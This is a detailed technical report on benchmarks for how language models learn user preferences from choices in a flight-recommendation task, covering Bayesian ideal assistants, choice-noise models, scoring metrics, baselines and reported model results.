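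Qiu and colleagues use an indicator function as the likelihood, which is 1 if a vector is consistent with the user's choice and 0 if it is not. The published formula does not specify how to treat ties, although "consistent" most naturally includes a vector under which the chosen flight ties for best. Either way, the function cannot give the 1/2 or 1/3 that their random tie-break requires. The effect on the average score is probably small, since only about one option set in twenty has a tie for best under a typical vector. If ties do count as fully consistent, the error favours users with few concerns, because their vectors produce ties most often. The extreme case would be the vector of four zeros, which is excluded. Every flight ties under this vector, so it would be consistent with every possible pick and would never become less probable relative to the user's true vector. With the correct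 likelihood, including it would do no harm, because its likelihood would be 1/3 in each round and 1/243 over five rounds.

The right likelihood depends on the rule the testers use. If the user always takes the first tied flight in the list, the likelihood is 1 for that flight and 0 for the others. Picking flight 2 in the table would then rule out hypothesis A, since a user who cared only about stops would have taken flight 1.

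### Differences too small to notice

So far, indifference has meant exactly equal utility, but people can also be indifferent because they don't notice a difference. In a 1956 paper on what he called semiorders, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined hundreds of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Unlike exact equality, this kind of indifference is not transitive.

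Lee and colleagues' "equal" threshold works the same way. For a traveller with a weight of −0.5 on price and a threshold of 0.08, flights with prices of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 have utilities of −0.40, −0.45 and −0.50. The traveller calls the first two flights equal and the last two equal, but prefers the first to the last.

An assistant that takes "equal" literally will rule out too many preference vectors. In the earlier example, exact equality left 74 of the 624 vectors. With a threshold of 0.08, the same answer leaves 174, so the assistant would wrongly discard 100. The threshold also means that doubling a preference vector can change the user's answers. Doubling the traveller's weight to −1 doubles the gaps between neighbouring prices to 0.10, and this traveller notices all of them.

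A sharp threshold is a simplification, because a person may miss a difference near the threshold one day and notice it the next. The choice rule needs some randomness to model this.

### Softmax choice

The most common way to add chance is softmax choice, in which better options are more likely to be picked but not certain to be. The probability that the user picks option o from option set O is

P(o) = exp(β·r(o; θ)) / Σ exp(β·r(o′; θ)), summed over every option o′ in O.

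The parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the best option. At β = 0, the user is equally likely to pick any option. As β grows, the user gets closer to always picking the best one. With two options, the choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons.

The three flights in the report's first example had utilities of −0.35 (A), −0.80 (B) and −0.45 (C). Their probabilities are:

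| β | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 73% | 1% | 27% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 1% |

A softmax user's mistakes are mostly choices of options that are almost as good as the best one. At β = 10, this user often takes C, which is almost as good as A, but hardly ever takes B. Options with equal utility have equal probability at every β, so testers need no separate tie rule. When β is very large, a softmax user behaves like one who picks the best option and breaks exact ties at random, and the formula gives the correct likelihood of 1/k for each of k options tied for best.

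A value of β means little without the scale of the utilities. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so doubling a user's weights has the same effect as doubling β. Puech and colleagues give the learning program the value of β and run their numerical simulator with β at 4 and at 12. Shen and colleagues instead infer a temperature τ, equivalent to 1/β, along with the weights, which they require to sum to 1 to fix their scale. Before any feedback, the median value of τ is 2. At that value, even with the clearest possible difference between two texts, the user picks the better one only 62% of the time. The method therefore initially treats users as unreliable and revises that assumption as feedback comes in.

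When the simulated users followed this choice rule and came from the assumed population, the method's 90% intervals for the weights, scaled by temperature, contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25, so its stated uncertainty was about right. This tests the calculation only under its own assumptions, and the intervals could be misleading for a user who errs in some other way. Shen and colleagues rescale the differences between two texts so that the largest is always 1, which keeps their direction but not their size. Their model therefore assumes that a user is as likely to err between two very different texts as between two nearly identical ones, provided that the differences have the same proportions.

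Softmax choice is known to give too much combined probability to options that are similar to each other. Suppose β is 10 and the testers add an exact copy of flight C to the set. The probability of picking A falls from 73% to 57%, because each copy of C gets its own share of the probability. A real traveller who preferred A would hardly change their mind on seeing C listed twice. Testers who draw flights at random will rarely produce exact copies, but a set with several similar flights has the same problem to a lesser degree.

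Softmax choice also forces the user to pick an option. Two older statistical models add "no difference" as a possible answer when someone compares two options. In P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model, a person picks an option only if it comes out ahead by some margin in a noisy comparison, which blurs Luce's sharp threshold. Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats "no difference" as a third option, which is most likely to be chosen when the other two are close.

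Discarding ties makes a user look more decisive than they are under Rao and Kupper's model, but not under Davidson's. If a user would pick A over B two thirds of the time when forced to choose, Rao and Kupper's model with a moderate margin might give 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for a tie. Without the ties, A wins 71% of the comparisons. Davidson's model might give 45%, 23% and 32%, and A still wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons. A's share never changes in Davidson's model because a tie takes probability from both options in the same proportion.

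### Mistakes that ignore how good the options are

The simplest model of error gives the user a fixed chance of picking something other than the best option, however much worse the other options are. Boutilier's users behave this way. If such a user errs 10 per cent of the time and is choosing among three flights, they pick the best flight with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. They are as likely to take the terrible flight B as the decent flight C. The model is reasonable for accidental clicks but poor for users who find a decision hard.

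Lee and colleagues built both kinds of error into their simulated teachers, changing one thing at a time. One teacher made softmax choices with β = 1. Another gave the opposite of its intended answer 10% of the time. A third, short-sighted teacher gave full weight to the last moment of a clip and multiplied the weight by 0.9 for each step further back, so a moment ten steps before the end counted for 35% as much. Learning programs generally learned well from teachers who gave correct answers, including those who could skip or answer "equal", but often did poorly with the softmax teacher and the one who made random mistakes.

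Asking more questions helps when a teacher errs at random, because the correct answers eventually outnumber the wrong ones. It doesn't help with a short-sighted teacher who otherwise never errs, because that teacher gives the same answer each time a question is repeated. More answers only add to the misleading evidence that the teacher wants a robot that finishes well.

Later work used these teachers as a starting point for methods that tolerate errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) focused on the teacher who makes random mistakes, because it had done the most damage. The program compares each answer with its current prediction. It learns from answers that roughly fit the prediction, ignores those that are far from it, and reverses those that are extremely far from it, on the assumption that the teacher meant the opposite. It did better than earlier methods on walking and object-handling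 tasks when answers contained errors.

This approach depends on the program's predictions being good enough to distinguish a mistake from new information about what the person wants. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's wrong decisions can compound, and they train the program before the first answers arrive partly to reduce this risk. With many answers from one teacher, the correct majority can keep the filter accurate, but the risk is greater with only five picks from a traveller. If the assistant predicts that everyone wants short flights, a traveller who picks a long one contradicts that prediction, and the pick may be the only evidence that this traveller likes long flights. A filter that ignored or reversed it would leave the assistant with its original assumption.

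By 2026, many testers were using a language model as the user, so the errors came from the model instead of a formula. Such a user may favor whichever answer it reads first, much like a user that breaks ties in a fixed order. To offset this, Puech and colleagues ask the model to judge each pair of tutoring answers in both orders and with both assignments of the labels A and B, four times each. They average the 16 results as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing one answer and the probability of choosing the other. If coming first adds a constant to an answer's log-odds, that constant cancels out in the average. They then convert the average to a choice probability and use a random draw to make each pick. All the programs being compared share the same draws, so two programs that show the same pair in the same order get the same answer, and neither benefits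 from luckier draws.

Shen and colleagues also ask in both orders, but keep a comparison only if the two answers agree. This too removes a constant preference for the first position, but it makes the user look more reliable. Suppose the two answers are independent softmax choices, each with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of one text. The odds that both answers favour that text, rather than both favouring the other, are then 4 to 1. Squaring the odds is the same as doubling β. A method that estimates β can adjust for this, but one that assumes the original β would overestimate the strength of the user's preferences.

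### An assistant that expects no mistakes

Qiu and colleagues had the flight user pick a flight that was not the best with some fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100%. They compared the Bayesian assistant with three versions of Gemma: the original, one trained on correct recommendations, and one trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant. All four match rates fell as errors increased. The Bayesian assistant did best when the user never erred, but at error rates between 10% and 60%, which the researchers call realistic, the version of Gemma trained to imitate it outperformed it.

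Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. But the Bayesian assistant in this comparison assumed that users never err. Its likelihood is 0 for any vector that doesn't fit the pick, so one mistake rules out the user's true preferences, and no later evidence can restore them. The chance that all five picks are free of errors falls quickly:

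| Error rate | Chance of no error in five picks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 1% |

The assistant can still make good recommendations after ruling out the true vector, because similar vectors may remain. But errors can also rule out every vector. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the program needs an extra rule to continue.

Gemma learned from examples in which the user never made a mistake, so its training did not teach it to allow for mistakes. Its advantage probably comes from imitating the Bayesian assistant imperfectly. The two made the same recommendation about 80% of the time in the ordinary test. A language model that only roughly follows the evidence does not rule anything out permanently, so a single odd choice by the user affects it less.

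A Bayesian assistant could allow for errors with a small change to the likelihood. With three flights, no ties and an error rate of ε, the likelihood is 1 − ε for a vector's best flight and ε/2 for each of the others. At an error rate of 30%, these are 0.70 and 0.15. A pick that contradicts the true vector then lowers its probability by a factor of about 4.7 relative to a vector that fits the pick, and later picks can reverse this. If the assistant knew the error rate and always recommended the flight most likely to match, no other assistant with the same information could beat it on average. The experiment therefore shows how much assuming a faultless user hurts performance, but it cannot show that a language model handles noise better than correct Bayesian reasoning.

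The formula also explains why an error rate of 60% is close to the limit for learning from the user's picks. At two thirds, the user picks each of the three flights equally often, so the picks contain no information about preferences. Above two thirds, the picks become informative again because the user picks the best flight less often than either of the others. At 100%, the user never picks the best flight, and an assistant that knew this could learn from every pick that the chosen flight was not the favourite.

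When the simulated user makes mistakes, testers also have to decide whether the correct recommendation is the flight the user picked or the one that best fits the user's preferences. At an error rate of 30%, an assistant that knows the preferences perfectly would match the user's pick only 70% of the time, but it would match the best flight every time, apart from ties.

The assistant doesn't need to know the exact error rate to avoid the worst outcome, which is ruling out the true vector. Assuming any rate above zero prevents that. But assuming too low a rate still makes the assistant overconfident. If it assumes 3 per cent, a pick that contradicts a vector makes that vector about 65 times less likely, when the correct factor for a user who errs 30 per cent of the time is below five.

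## What an ideal assistant could learn, and how to score a real one

A language model that matches the user's pick half the time may be reasoning badly, or it may be doing nearly as well as anyone could from five picks. To tell which, testers need to know how much those picks reveal about the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues measure this by running an ideal Bayesian assistant on the same task. This program knows the form of the user model, including the list of 624 possible preference vectors, but not which vector the user has.

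The program starts from a uniform prior, so each vector has a probability of 1/624. After every pick, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To recommend a flight, it averages the weights over all the vectors, counting each vector in proportion to its probability. This average is the *posterior mean*, and the program recommends the flight with the highest utility under it. Because utility is a weighted sum, a flight's utility under the average weights equals its average utility across the possible users:

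E[θ]·φ(o) = E[θ·φ(o)]

The program therefore recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

### Two rounds with eight users

To make the steps easier to follow, suppose a smaller population in which each user has a weight of −1, 0 or 1 on price and on duration, but not 0 on both. That leaves eight possible users, each with a prior probability of 1/8. Each round has two flights.

In round one, the assistant chooses between a cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) and an expensive, fast one (price 0.8, duration 0.2). Every user has a counterpart with the opposite weights, so the average weights are (0, 0) and the assistant can only guess. The user picks the cheap, slow flight. Its utility exceeds the other's by 0.6 × (duration weight − price weight), so three users would certainly have picked it and three would certainly have picked the other. The remaining two weight price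 and duration equally, so the flights tie and they would have picked it half the time.

In round two, the flights are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2), which differ only in price. The posterior mean is now (−1/2, 1/2), so the cheaper flight has a utility of 0 and the other has a utility of −0.3. The assistant recommends the cheaper flight, and the user picks it.

| Weights (price, duration) | Prior | Likelihood, round one | After round one | Likelihood, round two | After round two |
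|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| −1, 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| −1, −1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posterior mean is now (−5/6, 1/3). The assistant is fairly confident that this user dislikes high prices and leans towards thinking they like long flights.

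After the user's pick in round two, the assistant's probability that the user likes long flights fell from 5/8 to 1/2, even though both flights had the same duration. After round one, either a dislike of high prices or a liking for long flights could explain the pick. Round two supported the first explanation, which made the second less likely. An assistant that kept separate beliefs about each feature would not make this update.

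Swapping the two rounds would give the same final probabilities, because the order of multiplication does not matter. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use this property to check language models by shuffling the earlier rounds and testing whether the model agrees with the ideal assistant as often as before.

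### What choices cannot reveal

An assistant can't learn some facts about θ, however many picks it sees. The most familiar example is the overall scale of θ, which is why 80 of the flight test's users appear twice, as two vectors that differ only in scale. The two vectors start out equally probable and remain so after every pick, so the ideal assistant can never be more than 50% sure of either. If it were scored on naming the exact vector, it would be wrong half the time on these users, even though it could predict all their choices.

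Testers should therefore put weights on a common scale before comparing them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats a linear utility function as a direction, and scales its weights either to sum to 1 or to form a vector of length 1. The choice affects the measured size of an error, and the paper's guarantee for converting between the two scales allows an error to grow by a factor of up to the square root of the number of features, or two for four features.

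Another solution is to work with ratios. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) have a language model guess a traveller's preferences before seeing any choices. A utility weight has no natural unit, so the model has no basis for guessing one directly. They instead ask the model how many Swiss francs the traveller would pay to save an hour, and convert the answer into weights. The answer depends on the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight, which stays the same when both double.

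Picks also give no direct information about the weight on a feature that never varies. If every flight on offer is nonstop, stops add the same amount to each flight's utility. Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. In round one above, price and duration added up to 1 for both flights, so only the difference between the two weights mattered. If every option set followed this pattern, the users (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1) would remain equally likely no matter how many picks the assistant saw.

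A test won't reveal this ignorance if its scoring sets follow the same pattern, because the three users then choose alike and the assistant can match all of them. Their preferences lead to different choices only when the options are, say, a cheap, short flight at (0.2, 0.2) and an expensive, long one at (0.8, 0.8). The user with weights (−1, 0) takes the cheap flight, the user with (0, 1) takes the long one, and the user with (−1, 1) is indifferent. Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem by varying the features independently.

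An assistant can learn the scale of θ from a user's mistakes, because a softmax user with larger weights makes fewer of them. If β is 10 and two flights differ only by 0.1 in price, a user with a price weight of −1 picks the cheaper one 73% of the time, and a user with a weight of −0.5 picks it 62% of the time. An assistant that knows β can tell these users apart after dozens of such picks. If it doesn't know β, it can learn only the product of β and θ, so testers must assume a value for either β or the size of θ.

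Researchers have proved more general versions of these results for inverse reinforcement learning. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) covers a case close to the flight test, in which a person compares two sequences of events by softmax choice with a known β. With unlimited comparisons, a learner can work out the total reward of each sequence up to a constant added to all of them, which never changes a choice.

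When people act step by step, the rewards for individual steps are harder to determine. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that softmax behaviour with a known β doesn't reveal two kinds of change to the rewards. One adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out along the way, and the other moves reward between possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers people who always act optimally. Their behaviour reveals less, because any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions optimal is undetectable.

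### How much one pick can teach

Qiu and colleagues measure how much the assistant learns from a pick by the rise in the probability of the user's true vector, θ\*. If q is the assistant's belief, O the option set and o\* the user's pick, the *information gain* is

log q(θ\* | O, o\*) − log q(θ\*)

In the example with eight users, suppose the true user is (−1, 0). Round one raises this user's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Round two raises it from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.29. If the true user is (0, 1) instead, the gain in round two is −0.41, because the probability falls from 1/4 to 1/6. This user was indifferent between the flights, picked one at random, and happened to choose like someone who dislikes high prices, so the negative gain does not mean the assistant made an error.

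Bayes' rule also gives another way to write the gain:

information gain = log(likelihood of the pick under θ\*) − log(probability the assistant gave the pick)

For a user who never errs or faces a tie, the likelihood is 1, and the gain depends only on how much the pick surprised the assistant. The assistant learns nothing from a pick it had predicted with certainty. If it thought three flights were equally likely to be picked, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10.

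Five rounds of three flights are too few to identify every user. For any five option sets, there are only 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of picks, but the population has 544 users who choose differently. The assistant can still do well without identifying the user, since the preference vectors consistent with the user's picks may agree about most new flights.

Qiu and colleagues tested how much the choice of option sets matters. For each round, they drew 5,000 random sets, calculated how much the ideal assistant would gain from each, and used one with the gain they wanted. Average gains ranged from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 per round. The ideal assistant's match rate after five rounds rose steadily with the gain and was almost perfect at the top of the range. If gains are measured in natural logarithms, five rounds at 1.2 raise the true vector's probability from 1/624 to about 65%. Much of the ideal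 assistant's error in the ordinary test therefore comes from option sets that reveal little about the user's preferences.

An assistant could not choose such good sets, because calculating the gain requires knowing θ\*. It could only choose the set with the highest *expected* gain, averaged over the users it still considers possible. With three options, the expected gain cannot exceed log 3, so an average of 1.2 is higher than any assistant could expect. The researchers reached 1.2 by selecting sets on which the true user's pick would be surprising.

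They also suggest that a choice between flights that differ in only one feature could be especially informative. Whether it is depends on what the assistant already believes. At the start of the eight-user example, a pair that differs only in price has the same expected gain as the pair that trades price against duration. Three users prefer one flight, three prefer the other, and two are indifferent.

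### Ways to score an assistant

The *match rate* is the share of recommendations that are the same as the user's pick. It is easy to understand but treats all misses alike. In the report's first example, flight A had a utility of −0.35, C had −0.45 and B had −0.80. Recommending either C or B counts as one miss, although C is nearly as good as A and B is much worse.

*Regret* measures the utility the user loses, which is 0.10 for C and 0.45 for B. Doubling a user's weights doubles the regret from every bad recommendation, so users with larger weights count more in an average. In the flight test, dividing each user's weights by the sum of their absolute values corrects for this, because the best and worst possible flights are then 1 apart in utility for every user.

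*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) uses the same idea for prenatal testing. It scales every woman's utility function from 0 for her own death to 1 for a healthy birth. This makes utilities comparable only by convention, because we can't tell from two women's choices whether the difference between those outcomes is equally large for both.

Some researchers define "regret" differently. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) simulates users who have a favourite tool for each kind of task, such as ordering coffee, and tests whether an AI agent learns to choose it. A few requests name a tool, and the agent should then use that one. "Regret" here is the number of wrong choices over 500 rounds, which gives the match rate during learning. The paper also measures the match rate on new requests afterwards, and how often the agent's learned preferences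 rank the user's favourite tool first.

| How the agent chooses | Misses while learning | Match rate afterwards | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts past successes; language model handles named tools | 126 | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Also explores uncertain tools; language model handles named tools | 136 | 84.3% | 100.0% |
| Explores, without a language model | 140 | 80.4% | 99.9% |
| Language model chooses, with a full record of past results | 270 | 53.4% | 70.9% |
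| Language model chooses, with the exploring program's estimates | 344 | 34.1% | 82.7% |

The best agent depends on the score. Counting past successes led to the fewest misses during learning, while exploring caused some early misses but gave better recommendations later. The scores conflict more in the last two rows, which show that identifying a preference and acting on it are separate abilities. The language model that received the exploring program's estimates had better information about users' favourites than the one with the full record, but chose the right tool much less often.

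*Agreement with the ideal assistant* is the share of option sets in which the real assistant and the ideal one make the same recommendation. This measure gives credit for a reasonable inference that turns out wrong. In round two of the eight-user example, the evidence favoured the cheaper flight. If the user's weights had been (1, 1), recommending that flight would have counted as a miss but would still have matched the ideal assistant's recommendation.

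High agreement with the ideal assistant puts only loose limits on how often a model matches the user. Suppose the ideal assistant matches the user 81% of the time, as in the flight test, and a language model agrees with the ideal assistant 80% of the time. The model could match the user as little as 61% of the time, if every disagreement occurs where the ideal assistant is right, or as much as 99%, if the model is right every time the ideal assistant is wrong.

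Tsvilodub and colleagues report both scores, and their tests with noisy evidence show why both matter. When one of the user's picks was random, the ideal assistant's match rate on the fifth round fell from 81% to 68%. With three random picks it was 42%, so a language model that always agreed with the ideal assistant would have been wrong more than half the time. The ideal assistant treats every pick as the user's true favourite, and one that allowed for random picks could probably do better.

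Agreement on the top recommendation doesn't measure how confident each assistant was, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the language model and the ideal assistant assign to the three flights. They convert the ideal assistant's expected utilities into probabilities with the softmax formula, which requires a value of β. The task doesn't determine β, since the user normally makes no mistakes. The researchers use 4, the whole number that brought the ideal assistant closest to the models.

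Where the models disagreed with the ideal assistant, the one trained on its recommendations stayed closer to its probabilities than the one trained on users' actual picks. The average divergence was 0.42 versus 0.66 at a β of 1, and 0.38 versus 0.90 at a β of 4, so the gap between the two models more than doubled.

*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the assistant gave the user's pick, so it penalizes confident mistakes the most. Two assistants that always recommend the same flights have the same match rate, but the one with more accurate confidence has a lower log loss. Arcanjo and colleagues found that the choice of measure changed how useful their language model's guesses appeared. By log loss, a guess was roughly as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset, but by match rate it was only as useful as data from at most about six people on six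 of the seven datasets.

The *accuracy of stated beliefs* measures how well the assistant describes the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues ask the assistant to rate the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5. For price, 1 means that the user strongly favours cheap flights, and 5 that they strongly favour expensive ones. Comparing these ratings directly with the true weights would penalise errors of scale that don't affect predictions. If a user has four weights of −1, an assistant that answers 2 to every question understates each preference but can still predict every choice. The researchers therefore convert the ratings into average weights, use those to recommend flights, and calculate the match rate. The result can differ considerably from the match rate of the assistant's direct recommendations. For untrained Gemma 2 9B, recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs matched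 48% of the time, while its direct recommendations matched 37% of the time.

Asking about each feature separately loses information about how beliefs about one feature depend on beliefs about another. After round two of the eight-user example, the ideal assistant would report a 1/6 chance that the user does not care about price and a 1/6 chance that they like short flights. Multiplying these gives the user (0, −1) a probability of 1/36, although round one had ruled that user out. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the features as independent is a strong assumption. The assumption does not harm the next recommendation, which depends only on the average weight for each feature, but it would distort later updates.

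### Is the ideal assistant an upper bound?

For the match rate, Qiu and colleagues are not quite right to describe the ideal assistant as "the best performance that we can possibly expect from any system", even if every assumption about the users is correct.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a user's weights are (1, 0) and a 40% chance that they are (0, 1). It must recommend option X, with feature values (0.6, 0), or option Y, with (0.5, 0.5). A user with the first set of weights would pick X, and a user with the second would pick Y. The posterior mean is (0.6, 0.4), which gives X a utility of 0.36 and Y a utility of 0.50, so the assistant recommends Y.

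| Recommendation | Expected utility | Expected regret | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.36 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.06 | 40% |

Y is the safer choice because the first user loses only 0.1 by getting Y, while the second would lose 0.5 by getting X. But X scores higher on a test that counts matches. Choosing by the posterior mean maximises expected utility, so it is the right rule for a test that measures regret. To maximise the match rate, the assistant should instead add up the probabilities of the users who would pick each option and recommend the one with the highest total.

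That rule would be easy to run in the flight test, because the program only has to work out what each of the 624 users would pick. Its average match rate would be at least as high as the ideal assistant's 81%, and probably higher. The size of the difference depends on how often the two rules disagree, which could be measured with one extra run. Until then, 81% is a strong benchmark, but it hasn't been proven to be the maximum.

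The posterior mean also depends on how the testers write down each user's preferences. If they describe the second user as (0, 0.25) instead of (0, 1), that user still makes the same choices, but the posterior mean becomes (0.6, 0.1). X still has a utility of 0.36 and Y now has 0.35, so the assistant recommends X. Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for any method that averages over uncertain utility functions, and examined when such averages lead to sensible decisions. Counting how many probable users would pick each option avoids the problem because the count depends only on their choices.

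This matters in the flight test because the vectors have different lengths. A user with many large weights shifts the average more than an equally likely user with one small weight. Dividing each vector by the sum of its absolute weights would reduce this effect, but it would still be a decision about how to compare different users' utilities.

Even an assistant with the right recommendation rule is unbeatable only on average, over users who are drawn from its prior and follow its choice rule. An assistant that always recommends the cheapest flight will outperform it on users who want cheap flights, especially in early rounds. A small sample also makes the limit less exact, as when Qiu and colleagues had people play the assistant for 48 of the 624 users. And when users make mistakes to which the ideal assistant assigns zero probability, a language model can outperform it, as the earlier noise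 experiment showed.

### What to compare a score with

A match rate means little without baselines, such as chance, which is 33% with three flights. But an assistant can beat chance without learning anything, even when the population's preferences are balanced. Suppose half the users want the cheapest flight and half want the most expensive. Always recommending the cheapest matches 50% of the time, because nobody wants the flight in the middle. With four features the advantage is much smaller. A rough calculation that treats feature values as normally distributed puts the match rate of any fixed guess at about 35% on the flight test's population. Untrained Gemma achieved 37%, so a fixed guess would get about half of Gemma's gain over chance.

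Reports therefore need a second baseline, from an assistant that guesses common preferences and never updates. This baseline matters most when the simulated users resemble real people. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated users to preferences that human participants had stated, untrained Gemma's match rate rose from 37% to about 60%, because more of the users had preferences that matched its default assumptions.

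Arcanjo and colleagues tested such guesses on seven datasets of human choices about travel, cars, beer, credit cards and other subjects. Before seeing any of a person's choices, their method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with a language model's guess than with a prior that contained no information. On most datasets, the guess was almost as useful when the language model had only a description of the task and no information about the person.

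The ideal assistant is a third baseline that shows what an assistant could learn from the same picks. It should use the recommendation rule that fits the score, and testers should report its result after every round. In the flight test, for example, a match rate of 58% would equal the ideal assistant's after one pick but be far below it after five.

The last baseline is an assistant that is given the user's preferences, and its score is the ceiling. Ties limit that score to about 97% in the flight test, and the user's random mistakes lower it further if testers score recommendations against the user's actual picks. The gap between this ceiling and the ideal assistant's score measures the remaining uncertainty about the user, and the gap between the ideal assistant and the language model measures how much available evidence the model failed to use.

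Puech and colleagues show how much the choice of ceiling can affect a result. Their tutoring program shows two different answers at a time, and its regret is the sum of the utility lost on each. Even a program that knew the student perfectly would lose some utility, because only one of the answers can be the student's favourite. They subtract this unavoidable loss and set the scale so that random pairs score 0 and always showing the two best answers scores 100. On three groups of new simulated students, their program scored between 44 and 48. The best fixed weights for each student score only 81 to 85, and measured against that ceiling, the program achieved 54% to 57% of the possible improvement.

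## What the tests have found about language models

In the flight test, small language models learned almost nothing from a user's picks, and larger ones learned much less than they could have. Qiu and colleagues had eight models play the assistant: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model went through the five rounds three times with each of the 624 simulated users. Each match rate averages about 187,000 recommendations, so luck hardly affects it.

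| Assistant | After the first round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The three smallest models finished at 37% or 38%, barely above the roughly 35% that a fixed guess would get. Qiu and colleagues write that performance often levelled off after one round, which describes the small models well, but Llama 3 70B gained 13 points between the first round and the last, and Qwen 2.5 32B gained seven. The larger model did better in all three families, but Llama 3 70B still needed five picks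 to reach the match rate that the ideal assistant reached after one.

### People in the assistant's place

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 720 people online to play the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. After each recommendation, the participants learned which flight the user had picked and rated what they thought the user wanted. The researchers added an easy round, with flights that differed in only one feature, to screen out people who were not paying attention.

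People's match rate rose from 39% to 47%, which put them ahead of the small models and GPT-4.1 Mini but behind Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two larger Llama and Qwen models. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people. They recommended one of the flights shown in each round, so they had seen only four picks before their last recommendation, while the models had seen five before their final scoring.

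One of the 48 users strongly preferred early departures, weakly preferred short flights, and did not care about stops or price. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people who had little evidence about this user defaulted to recommending the cheapest flight. Of the 15 participants, ten did so in one of the three example option sets and nine did so in another. In the third set, only five recommended the $100 flight, although it was both the cheapest and the user's favourite, so this default explains at most some of their choices.

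### Changes that made no difference

The researchers tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's results. They prompted it to reason step by step before answering. They replaced the flight descriptions with the rescaled numbers, in case the wording was hard to interpret. They also extended the test to 30 rounds, in case the model was learning slowly. For each version, they measured the match rate both from the model's recommendations and from its ratings of the user's preferences.

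| Version of the test | Model's own recommendations | Calculated from its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 48% |
| Step-by-step thinking | 39% | 46% |
| Numbers instead of descriptions | 36% | 39% |
| 30 rounds | 37% | 43% |
| Model's own ratings added to the prompt | 38% | 53% |
| Ideal assistant's beliefs added to the prompt | 38% | 62% |

Nothing changed the model's own recommendations by more than two points. The model rated the user's preferences less accurately with six times as much evidence than it did after five rounds.

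### Inferring preferences and using them

To recommend the right flight, an assistant has to infer the user's weights and then apply them to the new flights. The last row of the table shows a test of the second step alone. The researchers described the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user in Gemma's prompt, so Gemma didn't have to infer the weights itself. Using those beliefs, Gemma recommended the right flight 38% of the time, compared with 81% for the ideal assistant.

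Gemma therefore could not have done well on this test even if it had inferred the user's preferences perfectly. It also didn't reliably repeat the preferences it had been given, since its own ratings of them led to the right flight only 62% of the time. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that describing the preferences another way might have worked better, and they ran this version only on Gemma 2 9B.

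The stronger models lost less at the second step. Recommendations calculated from Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings matched the user 57% of the time, six points more than its own recommendations and 24 points less than the ideal assistant's. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the two gaps were eight and 31 points. Most of the shortfall for these two models therefore came from errors in what they inferred or in how they reported it. People were about equally accurate either way, at 47% and 45%.

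### Training on right answers and on good guesses

Further training helped far more than any change to the prompt. Qiu and colleagues *fine-tuned* the smallest model in each family, which means they continued its training on examples chosen for one purpose. The examples were 6,240 five-round conversations between simulated users and an assistant, ten for each user. Training adjusted each model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the recommendations in those conversations, and took about an hour per model on four high-end chips.

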